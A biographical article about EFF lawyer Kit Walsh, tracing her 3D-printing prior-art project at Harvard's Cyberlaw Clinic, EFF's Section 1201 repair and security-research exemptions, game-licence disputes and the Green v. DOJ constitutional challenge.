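# Kit Walsh: a career in digital-rights law at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

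## Education, patent litigation and Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic

Kit Walsh is an American lawyer who works on copyright, free expression and artificial intelligence. She is the Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for civil liberties in technology. Her EFF staff profile, *Kit Walsh*, also lists net neutrality, neurotechnology and coders' rights among her fields. EFF uses "coders' rights" to mean the legal protection of programmers and developers, and it has a project of that name for people doing technology research.

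An organisation like EFF can try to change the law by suing, either in its own name or for a client whose case raises a question that matters to many other people. It can also file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit, which the judge is free to ignore. And it can write to government agencies, many of which take comments or evidence from the public before making decisions. Agency filings attract less attention than lawsuits, but they make up the best-documented work of Walsh's early career.

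Much of Walsh's later work involves two parts of US copyright law, fair use and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Fair use makes some unauthorised copying lawful. Courts judge it by the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the harm to the work's market, so a reviewer can usually quote a novel but not reprint the whole book. Section 1201 bans breaking digital locks and supplying tools to break them. A digital lock is encryption, a password check or another technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. The ban applies whatever the person does after breaking the lock. Someone who cracks the encryption on a film to quote thirty seconds of it may face a claim even if the quotation would have been fair use, unless the Librarian of Congress has exempted that kind of lock-breaking in a process held every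 three years.

### From neuroscience to patent litigation

Walsh earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience at MIT, where she studied brain-computer interfaces and, in EFF's wording, "designed cyborgs and artificial bacteria". She then earned a law degree from Harvard. She also worked for Science Commons, a project to make scientific research easier to share, and for US Senator Edward Kennedy, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Kit Walsh*, an author biography from her years at Harvard's clinic.

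She then went into private practice. Truthout's author biography, *Kit Walsh*, identifies the firm as Wolf, Greenfield & Sacks, where she litigated patent, trademark and copyright cases in courts across the country. Her appellate work was in Boston and Washington, D.C., where the Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole United States.

Walsh next worked as a Clinical Instructional Fellow at the Cyberlaw Clinic, part of what was then Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. In a law school clinic, students handle real legal work under a qualified lawyer's supervision. This one takes matters about the internet, new technology and intellectual property, according to Idealist's *Harvard Law School, Cyberlaw Clinic*. Tech Policy Press' *Kendra Albert* describes a later instructor's job there as teaching students to practise law by working with clients who pay nothing. Walsh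 led the clinic's patent practice and, according to EFF, its civil liberties practice.

Walsh explained the connection between those two practices in an interview with Harvard Law School's clinical office, quoted in the Cyberlaw Clinic's *HLS Clinical Office* (2014): "The laws that govern information are the laws that govern how we express ourselves". She also called herself "an activist at heart". The projects she described came from both sides of her work and included the "podcast patent" case and an amicus effort about police use of mobile phone location data.

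### The 3D-printing patent project

The clinic's project with EFF against overbroad 3D-printing patents has left a long paper trail, with Walsh's signature on part of it.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, usually twenty years from filing. The numbered claims at the end of the patent define what the owner controls. To be patentable, an invention must be new and not obvious to someone who knows the field. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office test both conditions against "prior art", which is what was already public before the application. A single earlier document that describes everything in a claim defeats it, and several documents together can show that the claimed step was obvious.

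Patent examiners can only use the prior art they find. Much of what 3D-printing hobbyists had worked out was on mailing lists and web forums, which are harder to search than older patents.

For years, outsiders had little chance to help patent examiners. Between 2007 and 2011, the Patent Office and New York Law School ran a pilot called Peer to Patent, which crowdsourced prior art online, but only for applicants who consented. Harvey (2014), a director at the Patent Office, described participation as "good but tempered". The America Invents Act of 2011 removed the need for consent. From 16 September 2012, anyone could send the office publications relevant to a pending application, including one filed before that date.

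Under the patent office's rule in the Federal Register (2012), a submission must arrive before the office gives notice that it will allow the patent. It must also arrive within six months of the application's first publication or before the examiner first rejects a claim, whichever is later. The sender must briefly explain why each document is relevant. A first submission of up to three documents is free.

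EFF and the clinic announced their project in October 2012, a few weeks after the procedure opened. EFF argued that cheap home printers existed because the core patents on 3D printing had begun to expire, and it feared that "creative" drafting would let applicants patent the same ideas again. It asked volunteers to look for threatening applications and for documents that predated them, including websites, doctoral theses and emails to public lists.

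Students did much of the sifting through patent applications that semester, and by mid-December they had listed those with worryingly broad claims, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Call for 3D Printing Prior Art* (2012). The partners published requests for evidence against these applications.

One of the targeted patent applications belonged to Stratasys, a 3D printer manufacturer. Printers that lay down melted plastic need temporary supports beneath overhanging parts. Stratasys claimed a way of computing the support's shape: take the outline of a layer, draw around it the tightest shape that has no inward dents, shrink that shape, enlarge the original outline, and build a new boundary from the two. EFF's *Request for References for Patent App. No. 12/687,996* described this as basic mathematics that hobbyists had probably tried already. The examiner needed a dated document as evidence,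 and the window for submitting one would close as soon as the examiner acted, which could be "any day now".

Another target was an application by 3D Systems, a rival manufacturer, for a printing material that hardens chemically after it leaves the nozzle. The company claimed every kind of chemical curing, although its description covered only curing by ultraviolet light. EFF's *Request for References U.S. Patent App. No. 13/043,876* predicted that the examiner would narrow the claim to ultraviolet light anyway. EFF therefore asked volunteers to look first for earlier examples of using ultraviolet light to cure plastic that was already solid.

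For some applications, the partners also used Ask Patents, a question-and-answer site where anyone could post prior art and others could vote on it.

The clinic hand-delivered its submissions on those two applications to the Patent Office's campus in Alexandria, Virginia, on 23 January 2013, while the office was holding its first meeting with the 3D-printing industry. Walsh attended as supervisor with a student, Charlie Stiernberg, according to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Crowdsourcing Prior Art for 3D Printing* (2013). Stratasys and 3D Systems, the companies whose applications the clinic was challenging, also attended.

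Four more submissions had followed by the end of April, when Boing Boing's *EFF challenges bogus 3D printing patents* (2013) reported the campaign. They targeted a method of printing objects whose colour or hardness varies inside them, a ribbon-shaped plastic filament, a chocolate printer, and a process for making solid objects from powder. EFF announced that the Patent Office had accepted all the submissions so far. Acceptance meant only that they met the formal requirements.

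Walsh signed the powder filing as EFF's counsel on 4 April 2013. It accompanies the USPTO's standard form, *Third-Party Submission Under 37 CFR 1.290*. The patent application, by Satoshi Abe and three co-inventors, concerned machines that fuse powder with a laser, layer by layer, while gas flows through the chamber. Walsh cited two documents against claims 14 to 27. One was an earlier US patent to Stucker and others, on a laser-sintering system with a unit that regulated the temperature and the amount of nitrogen in the chamber and filtered the air. The other was a technical paper by Paul Forderhase and Richard Corden about printing wax parts without curling. They had fitted metal boxes that sent cold gas over the supply of wax powder and kept the gas away from the part being built.

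In each case Walsh cited the page or column and stated only that the older gas flow "is similar to" the claimed one. She did not argue that the claims were invalid, because the rules did not allow it.

### A dispute over what the project would achieve

Two patent lawyers at the firm Finnegan, Hornick and Bhushan (2013), soon objected in *Crowdsourcing Prior Art to Defeat 3D Printing Patent Applications* that Congress had meant the procedure to help examiners, and that EFF and the hobbyists were using it "as a sword" to oppose patents they disliked. They also predicted that hobbyists might end up facing fewer and narrower patents that were much harder to overturn. An outsider has no further part in the case after filing, while the applicant can rewrite the claims to avoid the prior art, so any patent that results has already survived what may be the best evidence against it. Hornick and Bhushan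 wondered whether hobbyists would do better to save their strongest documents for a challenge after the patent issued.

Walsh replied on 3 June 2013, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *3dprintingindustry.com Addresses Pre-Issuance Submission Project* (2013). In *Insider Insight*, Walsh wrote that people can disagree about whether patent law does more harm than good, but nobody should want the patent office to grant an overly broad patent "due to ignorance of critical ...". Her critics conceded that more prior art would mean fewer and narrower patents, which implies that the office was issuing invalid ones. She answered the charge that she was opposing patents indirectly by noting that the office forbids argument in submissions and that the clinic's own were "very dry, bare-bones explanations", a description the April filing supports.

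Walsh did not address the prediction about stronger patents. Its importance depends on the project's aim. When EFF launched the project, it said 3D printing was "particularly unsuitable for patenting", and by that standard a narrow patent that nobody can overturn is a partial defeat. She defended a more modest aim, that no patent should be broader than the law allows, and a narrower patent meets it.

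### What became of the applications

At least four of the six applications became patents, and for two of them the original claims can be set beside the granted ones.

The first is the application on objects with varying properties. Steingart and Chen (2012), in *Fabrication of Non-Homogeneous Articles Via Additive Manufacturing Using Three-Dimensional Voxel-Based Models*, claimed a manufacturing method. They also claimed a system made up of little more than a user interface, design software that assigns physical properties to each small cube of a digital model, and a matching printer. The office granted 3D Systems a patent on 13 August 2013, without the method claims. Every remaining claim covered a system that cures resin with light and specifies the light frequency for at least some of the printed dots. Most hobby printers of the time melted plastic filament instead of curing resin, so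 the new condition would seem to exclude them from the patent's coverage. Justia's record of the granted patent, *Fabrication of non-homogeneous articles via additive manufacturing using three-dimensional voxel-based models*, lists the clinic's submission among the references cited.

Stratasys also had to accept narrower patent claims for its support structures. Two of its three main claims had originally covered computation alone, so software could have infringed them without printing anything. In the granted version, which RPX's *Method for generating and building support structures with deposition-based digital manufacturing systems* reproduces, all three end with a printer building the support. The support's shape must also become simpler from each layer to the one below, and it must take up less volume than a plain block with vertical walls. Stratasys also filed a continuation of the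 original application, as Justia's *Method for generating and building support structures with deposition-based digital manufacturing systems* records.

It is hard to tell how much of this narrowing the project caused. Applicants routinely narrow their claims during examination without outside involvement, and EFF had expected the examiner to narrow the curing claim unprompted. The evidence is strongest for the 3D Systems patent of August 2013, because the patent lists the clinic's submission among its references, but the list does not show which document led to the change.

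The other applicants also obtained patents. The office granted the chocolate patent, RPX's *Additive manufacturing system and method for printing customized chocolate confections*, whose first claim covers a printer with a loop that keeps the chocolate circulating and tempered. Stratasys received its ribbon patent, *Ribbon filament and assembly for use in extrusion-based digital manufacturing systems* (Batchelder, Swanson and Crump, 2017), in March 2017, nearly five years after it applied. That same month, 3D Systems obtained a US patent on a build material, *Build material and applications thereof* (Xu and Stockwell, 2017), from a 2016 application. A European patent with the same title followed in 2018 and traces back to the US application that the clinic had challenged (European Patent Office, 2018). On the whole, Hornick and Bhushan's forecast was better, because patents issued and were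 narrower where a comparison is possible.

EFF and the clinic had planned to move on to mesh networking, in which devices pass data to one another without a central hub. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Excitement About 3D Printing and Patents* (2013) said Walsh would write up the lessons of the 3D-printing work so that people without legal training could make their own submissions.

### The move to EFF

Walsh left the clinic at the end of June 2014 to work for EFF (Cyberlaw Clinic, 2014), which had been her client since at least the spring of 2013. As a staff attorney there, she worked on free speech, net neutrality, copyright and coders' rights before she became a director.

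## Repair, security research and users' rights at EFF

In November 2014, about four months after Walsh joined EFF, the organization asked the Copyright Office for six exemptions from Section 1201. EFF named her as lead drafter of the two petitions about vehicles. Unlike the 3D-printing submissions, which also went to a government agency, these petitions were allowed to include arguments.

### How an exemption is won

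Anyone may ask the Librarian of Congress for an exemption. The Copyright Office sorts the petitions into classes and takes three rounds of written comments: supporters send their legal arguments and evidence, opponents respond, and supporters reply. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, and then makes a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the rule.

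The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), describes the test as whether the ban harms, or is likely to harm within three years, people's ability to make "noninfringing uses" of a class of works. Supporters therefore have to show that the ban hinders a use that is lawful under the rest of copyright law, often because it is fair use. The Librarian also has to consider the effect on the market for the works and on teaching, research, criticism and preservation.

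An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it. In 2014, renewal meant proving the case again from the beginning. The U.S. Copyright Office has since introduced a shorter procedure, in which supporters fill in a form and swear that the need continues, according to the trade magazine 24x7. If an opponent raises a serious objection, the exemption goes back through the full process. Anyone who wants to widen an exemption must file both a renewal petition and a new petition, according to the office's *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

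The exemptions don't make it legal to supply the tools, because Congress let the Librarian lift only the ban on breaking access locks. A driver may therefore be allowed to unlock her car's software, but selling her a program to do it is still illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office recorded that some commenters in its 2016 study proposed changing the law so that others could help with lawful lock-breaking, but that would take an act of Congress.

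Walsh disliked the process from the start. "Technologists and artists should not have to get permission from Washington," she said in EFF's announcement of the six requests, especially when they can ask only once every three years.

### The vehicle petitions

The office received 44 requests in that round, according to CIO's *EFF urges car-repair, DVD-remixing exemptions to copyright law*. Walsh is listed first on EFF's *Petition of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2014), which asked for permission to repair and modify vehicles, and on a companion petition of the same title, which covered safety and security research. Both petitions also list her EFF colleagues Corynne McSherry and Mitch Stoltz, the outside lawyer Marcia Hofmann and a New York University law clinic.

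A modern car has scores of small computers that control systems such as fuel, ignition and brakes. Copyright law treats their built-in software, or firmware, as a literary work. *Comment of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015), which again lists Walsh first, describes how manufacturers restrict access to this firmware. Some of the computers send a "challenge" and release their firmware only to someone who returns the right number, which differs from car to car. Guessing a 16-bit number takes a little over a week, so researchers more often extract it from official updates or diagnostic tools. Some manufacturers encrypt the firmware itself, and others disable the connectors that would let a technician read the memory chip directly.

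Owners had ordinary reasons to want access. If an owner replaces the gears, the computer needs the new measurements or the speedometer will be wrong. A replacement engine may not run until someone calibrates it with the computer or resets the anti-theft system. Mechanics often switch off one sensor or fan at a time to find which part is causing a fault, which also requires changing the software. Other owners wanted to adjust an engine for high altitude, or cap the car's speed before lending it to a teenager. The tuning company Dinan, faced with BMW's encryption, had built its own replacement computer, but few individual owners could do that.

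EFF's main legal argument was fair use, and it followed the four parts of the test:

- Owners were interested in what the code did, and they were not using it as a substitute for the manufacturer's product.
- Firmware is largely functional, and nobody can examine the parts that copyright does not protect without copying the whole.
- Copying all of it was reasonable because the relevant function might be anywhere in the code.
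- The market would not suffer, since a person has to buy the car before tinkering with its software.

EFF also relied on Section 117 of the Copyright Act, which gives the owner of a copy of a program some freedom to copy and adapt it.

The argument for security research was easier, because the fair use statute lists research and the Librarian had exempted security testing of video games in 2010. EFF cited an error in the 2010 Toyota Prius's anti-lock braking software as the kind of fault researchers could find. It also reported that the well-known car researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had examined 27 locked control units but managed to inspect the firmware on only two.

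In the February 2015 comment, EFF asked for the repair exemption to also cover lists of diagnostic codes and parts specifications. Ford had just sued Autel, a maker of diagnostic tools, for allegedly breaking the encryption on such a list. The lawsuit gave EFF useful evidence that the legal risk was real.

### Carmakers, regulators and Volkswagen

General Motors filed against the repair exemption, which a University of Southern California law clinic, the farm-tool group Farm Hack and the repair company iFixit had also requested. General Motors and the tractor maker John Deere both disputed that someone who buys a vehicle owns the software in it. Deere argued that the buyer gets only an implied licence to run the software for the life of the machine. If so, Section 117 is little help to the buyer. But EFF's main argument was fair use, which does not depend on owning the copy, so this objection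 did not defeat it.

The opponents also argued that owners who could rewrite the software might make vehicles unsafe or more polluting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the exemption in July 2015, arguing that the locks help prevent tampering with emissions controls. EFF answered that safety and pollution laws already forbid such tampering, and that copyright law has a different purpose.

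Two months later, on 18 September, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Walsh argued on EFF's blog that independent researchers could have found the code sooner if Section 1201 had not deterred them. That is hard to prove, and the West Virginia University engineers whose work exposed the cheating had measured exhaust on the road and did not need to read the code. The scandal still weakened the EPA's objection, because the locks the agency wanted to keep to stop owners from polluting had also hidden a manufacturer's cheating.

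The Librarian granted both vehicle exemptions in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2015. The Register had accepted that copying and altering vehicle software for repair could be lawful. The repair exemption covered cars, trucks and tractors, and it extended to lawful modification, so EFF got most of what it had asked for. It came with several limits:

- It left out software mainly for entertainment or telematics, the systems that send data to and from a vehicle.
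- The owner had to do the work.
- The work could not break any other law, including the rules of the EPA and the Department of Transportation.
- Nobody could use the exemption for its first twelve months, a delay meant to give those agencies time to prepare.

In *Will Software Copyright Protection Control the Future Development of Vehicles*, the law firm Warner Norcross + Judd expected any exemption to cover only vehicles or functions that the agencies did not regulate. The Librarian of Congress instead let owners access the software in regulated vehicles and left enforcement of other laws to the agencies, which was close to EFF's position.

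The owner-only limit was a more serious loss, because most people do not repair their own engine software. EFF had asked for an exemption that covered work done "by or on behalf of" the owner. IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress* (2015) was therefore sceptical of EFF's claim of a victory for users, describing the exemptions as "wonderful" for people who could hack their own vehicles but useless to anyone who had to hire help.

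EFF said it was glad of its victories "despite this ridiculous system". Walsh called the delay unjustified. Because of the delay, owners could use the three-year exemption for only two years.

### Repair beyond cars

In the next round, EFF proposed a single exemption for the repair and lawful modification of anything that contains software, instead of asking device by device. Walsh, listed as a staff attorney, was the contact for its December 2017 repair filing with two industry groups, the Owners' Rights Initiative and the Association of Service and Computer Dealers International.

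The Librarian refused in October 2018. The new rule added phones, home appliances and home systems such as thermostats to the repair exemption, but EFF complained that this did not "come close" to covering the personal devices people own. The rule also did not let people modify these newly added devices, although they could already modify vehicles. The same round let people jailbreak voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo, which means removing the manufacturer's limits on what software a device will run. It also let security researchers examine almost any computer system, rather than only listed types of device.

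The new rule fixed the main defect of the 2015 rule. iFixit reported that third parties could now do repairs for an owner, and that the vehicle exemption now covered diagnostic data from telematics systems. But the statute still banned selling services that break digital locks, so a garage had a better defence than before but still faced some legal risk.

EFF's announcement of the 2018 results is the earliest document found that calls Walsh a senior staff attorney, which places her promotion between December 2017 and October 2018. In it, she said the new exemptions "don't cure the law's fatal flaws", having in mind EFF's lawsuit challenging Section 1201 itself. She still held the post in November 2021, when EFF's staff page also listed net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, among her subjects.

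EFF got more of its repair proposal in 2021. The Verge (2021) reported that the new rule adopted proposals from EFF, iFixit and others. The Librarian replaced the list of household devices with a general category, devices designed mainly for consumers. Boats, which the 2018 rule had left out, now appear beside cars and tractors in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, a list of the exemptions now in force. Owners may modify their vehicles as well as repair them, but the exemption for consumer devices allows only diagnosis, maintenance and repair. EFF has thus won nearly everything it proposed on repair in 2017, but nothing it proposed on modification.

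The final rule in the 2024 round contained three new exemptions, according to MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research*. The Copyright Office had already said it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (U.S. Copyright Office (2023)). Vehicle owners and lessees gained the right to access, store and share operational data, such as records of how a vehicle has been running. Shops and restaurants gained a repair exemption for commercial food equipment. The office turned down a request to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The office found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from Section 1201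 would not change.

### The round due in 2027

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The vehicle, consumer-device and security-research exemptions are therefore likely to continue. The medical-device exemption must go through the full process again because opponents raised a sufficient objection, and it is now part of one of ten classes open for comment. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

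Those opponents have a difficult case to make. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2026 that using copyrighted software and data to repair medical devices is fair use, rejecting a challenge by two industry groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*. The ruling addresses whether the use is lawful, but supporters still have to show that the ban interferes with repairs.

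The people in charge of the process may also change. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, give several powers directly to the Register and make the Register a presidential appointee. EFF opposed the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), arguing that the office already has great influence over technology policy and that the bill would make it more political. The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

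### Licence terms and games

An exemption protects people from Section 1201 but not from the terms a company writes into a licence. Walsh and McSherry wrote about end-user licences in 2017, and Walsh wrote about the Open Gaming License for Dungeons & Dragons in January 2023.

The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, had offered the licence since 2000 to let others publish adventures and rules based on its own. A leaked draft of a new version would have withdrawn authorisation for the old one and charged the largest publishers a royalty. Many small companies had built their businesses on the old terms and believed they were permanent.

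Walsh explained that copyright does not protect the rules of a game, only the particular words and pictures that express them, so people were already free to use much of what the licence appeared to give them. By accepting it, they had also promised not to use certain names and other material that the law might have let them use. She also warned that "perpetual", the word used in the old licence, does not mean "irrevocable". A perpetual licence has no end date, but its owner may still be able to withdraw it.

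Wizards of the Coast said it needed new terms to keep its material out of hateful products and blockchain games, and to stop large corporations from using a licence meant for fans and small creators. On 27 January 2023, after weeks of protest, it left the old licence in place and released the core rules under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence. This dealt with the problem Walsh had identified, although the company backed down more because customers were angry than because of any legal argument.

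Walsh's article *Online Gaming's Final Boss*, which Techdirt republished on 13 January 2026, concerns a dispute over the online game EverQuest that has gone worse for fans. For decades, players have connected the official EverQuest program to servers run by other fans, who change how the game plays. Daybreak, the game's current owner, sued the makers of one such server, The Hero's Journey, alleging that they copied EverQuest's visuals and characters and cut into Daybreak's income.

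Daybreak showed the judge pairs of matching images from the official game and the fan version. Walsh objected that the images matched because both came from the official program, which players had lawfully downloaded from Daybreak's own source. She thought the judge missed this and cut the copyright analysis short. The two sides went into private arbitration, and Daybreak began sending the judge's order to other fan projects, though the order does not bind them. Dozens of servers closed. Daybreak also persuaded the maintainers of EQEmulator, the software most fan servers run on, to adopt terms that let Daybreak shut down any server "for any reason or no reason".

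Walsh's point about the images strongly answers the claim of copying, but she says less about the lost income, which also counts in judging fair use. She argued that fan servers bring in players and goodwill. That may be true of most of them, but it does not show that Daybreak lost no money because of this one. The Librarian's exemption for old video games would not have helped the modders, since it allows players to revive a game only after the company has stopped supporting its servers, and EverQuest is still running.

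## The constitutional challenge to Section 1201

Every exemption EFF won left the ban itself in place. On 21 July 2016, EFF sued the Justice Department, the Library of Congress and the Copyright Office, arguing that Section 1201 violates the First Amendment. Its clients were Matthew Green, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University; Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an electrical engineer in Singapore; and Huang's company, Alphamax. Eight years later, an appeals court ruled against EFF on the main claims in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

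### What Green and Huang wanted to do

Green looks for security flaws and reports them to manufacturers. Green and Huang (2016) said in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* that Green's team had found serious flaws in the anti-theft systems of millions of Ford, Toyota and Nissan vehicles. He wanted to examine toll-collection systems, medical devices and the industrial equipment that guards the encryption keys for card payments. The security exemption of October 2015 covered mainly consumer devices, land vehicles and some implanted medical devices, so it left out much of what he wanted to study.

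Green was also writing a book that would include code for getting past digital locks. No exemption covers supplying tools for this, and a book containing working code might count as such a tool. Green expected royalties, which increased his risk because a wilful violation for financial gain carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

Huang wanted to sell the NeTVCR, a device that would decrypt HDMI video so that people could record it, convert it or combine it with other material. A viewer could put a commentator's live blog beside a presidential debate, or a teacher could run two films side by side. The signal that runs through an HDMI cable from a disc player to a television is often encrypted with HDCP, which Intel developed, and manufacturers obtain the keys by promising to restrict copying. Huang's existing product, the NeTV, could lay text or graphics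 over the picture without decrypting it. Someone had anonymously posted the HDCP master key online in 2010, so decrypting the signal would not be very difficult, but Intel had said it would sue anyone who used the key to build an unauthorised device.

### Walsh's part in the case

Walsh, Corynne McSherry and Adam Schwartz were the three EFF lawyers named on EFF's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2016), an early request to protect Green from prosecution during the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini was co-counsel. Walsh was also named on the briefs in the first appeal, with McSherry, Brian Willen and Lauren Gallo White. McSherry argued the appeal in September 2022. EFF's announcement of the appeal quoted Walsh, then a senior staff attorney, calling the law a "censorship regime".

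The 2024 appeal ruling does not list Walsh among the lawyers. McSherry, Mitch Stoltz, Willen and White were on the briefs, and Benjamin Margo argued the case. The lawyers worked on the arguments jointly throughout, and the court papers do not show who drafted which arguments.

### Attacking a law and attacking its use

A plaintiff who challenges a law "as applied" asks a court to stop the government from enforcing it against her. If Huang had won an as-applied challenge, he could have sold the NeTVCR, but Section 1201 would still have applied to everyone else. A "facial" challenge asks the court to strike the law down for everyone.

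Judges are reluctant to strike down an entire law, because doing so would throw out its proper uses along with its improper ones. Free-speech law sometimes allows it, and EFF relied on two doctrines. Under "overbreadth", a law is invalid if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Under the second doctrine, courts presume that "prior restraints", requirements to get official permission before speaking, are invalid.

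The complaint challenged Section 1201 both on its face and as applied to Green, Huang and Alphamax. It also challenged the Librarian's refusal to grant particular exemptions in 2015, partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions.

### The arguments and the government's replies

EFF argued that people often cannot comment on a work, or use it in their own speech, until they have access to it. A researcher has to read code before publishing on its flaws, and a film-maker needs the footage before she can comment on it. EFF added that code is itself speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. The government replied that breaking a digital lock is conduct and that the protected speech comes afterwards. It cited two Supreme Court cases, one brought by a man who wanted to visit Cuba to inform himself and the other over reporters'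 access to a county jail. The man and the reporters lost because the right to publish does not include an unlimited right to gather information. The government conceded, however, that the First Amendment protected Green's plan to publish decryption code.

EFF next argued from fair use. The Supreme Court has called fair use one of copyright's "built-in First Amendment accommodations" and has said that copyright laws need no further free-speech review if they leave copyright's traditional limits unchanged. EFF argued that Congress had bypassed this accommodation, because fair use does not excuse breaking a digital lock, and therefore had to justify the law under the First Amendment. The government responded that once Green's code or Huang's device was in circulation, nobody could restrict it to people with lawful purposes, and copyright owners might stop putting their works online.

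The remaining argument was that the exemption rulemaking works like a censorship board. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state film board, the Supreme Court required such boards to decide promptly, allow quick review by a judge, and go to court themselves if they wanted to suppress a film. Under Section 1201, an applicant may wait three years to be heard and must carry the burden of proof. The Librarian may also weigh "such other factors as the Librarian considers appropriate". The complaint cited results that appeared to favor some speakers over others, such as a 2015 exemption for film clips that covered documentary makers but not makers of fictional films.

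The government argued that the exemption process was not licensing. It said that the Librarian of Congress rules on classes of use and does not vet individual speakers, that the restriction concerns access to other people's works, and that an exemption only loosens a ban that is valid anyway.

### The district court: 2019 and 2021

Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took almost three years to rule on the government's motion to dismiss. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2019), he agreed that code is speech, comparing it to a recipe or a musical score. But code also makes a computer do something, and he held that Section 1201 targets only that function. He therefore found the law "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out speech for its message, so it had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny". Under that test, a law must serve a substantial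 government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Sullivan dismissed both facial claims. He rejected the overbreadth claim because he found no real difference between the harm the plaintiffs alleged to others and the harm they alleged to themselves, so he saw no reason to look beyond their own case. He rejected the prior restraint claim because they had not alleged that the Librarian refused anyone an exemption because of a message or viewpoint. He also dismissed the Administrative Procedure Act claims, holding that the Library of Congress is not an "agency" under that statute. The as-applied claims survived because the government had offered no facts to support its warnings about piracy.

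By the time Green and Huang asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have protected them until the case was decided, the government had found evidence. The 2018 exemption also allowed Green's research, leaving only his book in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the injunction in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* on 15 July 2021. Judge Sullivan thought the book was probably lawful, since its main purpose was to teach and it was not designed or marketed for breaking locks.

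Huang applied for an exemption in 2017, and the Register turned him down for not describing his intended uses fully enough. In that proceeding he did not dispute that his device could let people record almost anything on a modern television and put it online. The president of the company that licenses HDCP swore that products like it would "eviscerate" nearly every system protecting video. The president had an obvious commercial interest, and the master key had been public for more than a decade. Still, a finished product that anyone can plug in is a greater threat than a key that only an engineer can use, and Huang had offered little evidence about how many people needed the NeTVCR for fair use.

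### The first appeal

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal on 6 December 2022. Tatel (2022), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, wrote for three judges that the court had no power yet to consider the facial claims, because an appeal normally has to wait for a final judgment and the as-applied claims were still pending in the district court.

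Green lost, but the government conceded much of what he wanted. When a judge asked whether Green could legally publish his book even if a reader could piece together a lock-breaking tool from its code, the government's lawyer answered, "That is correct." Because Green no longer faced a credible threat of prosecution, he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs, to seek an injunction.

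Huang lost on the merits, in an opinion by Tatel that relied on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year about billboards. Austin treated signs differently if they advertised something located elsewhere, and the Supreme Court held that this rule was content-neutral even though an official had to read a sign to apply it. Tatel reasoned that Section 1201 likewise requires someone to read code only to learn what it does. He wrote that the law "easily survives" intermediate scrutiny. EFF's team had devoted most of Huang's brief to the stricter test for content-based laws, and Tatel wrote that Huang offered "no meaningful response" on intermediate scrutiny.

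The Association of American Publishers, which had filed an amicus brief supporting the government, later described this decision as a rejection of the as-applied challenge. The court had decided only that Huang was unlikely to win. But two years later the D.C. Circuit itself described the ruling in nearly the same way as the publishers, so the distinction may not help the next person with a similar device much.

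### The second appeal

Green and Huang dropped their as-applied claims, which allowed the district court to enter final judgment on 9 May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2024). They could then appeal Sullivan's 2019 dismissal of their facial claims, but this meant asking the court to strike down the law for everyone, without a live dispute about a particular book or device.

In its opening brief, EFF (2023) put its licensing argument ahead of its overbreadth argument. It argued that the rulemaking lacked the "narrow, objective, and definite standards" the Constitution requires and did not provide the prompt decision and prompt review that *Freedman* requires. In reply to the government, EFF (2024) also argued that the 2022 decision did not govern the overbreadth claim.

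The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges on 2 August 2024. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, Pillard (2024) wrote that much of what the ban covers has nothing to do with expression, because digital locks now protect the software in cars, medical devices and household appliances, and repairing a smart alarm clock is not speech. She also cited the Librarian's repair exemption to show that even lawful lock-breaking is often not expressive. EFF had spent a decade winning and widening that exemption, and the breadth it had demonstrated in those proceedings now counted against its constitutional challenge.

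None of the plaintiffs' examples of burdened speech persuaded the court. One concerned a fifth-grade teacher who wants to copy a clip from an encrypted DVD. Pillard answered that he could play the disc in class and fast-forward to the clip, and that an existing exemption covered him anyway. She saw no First Amendment right to obtain a work in the most convenient form, just as a theatre critic has no right to ignore a ban on photography because a picture would improve the review. She also did not accept that the Constitution protects every fair use, noting that courts once treated abridging a book as fair and Congress later gave that right to authors.

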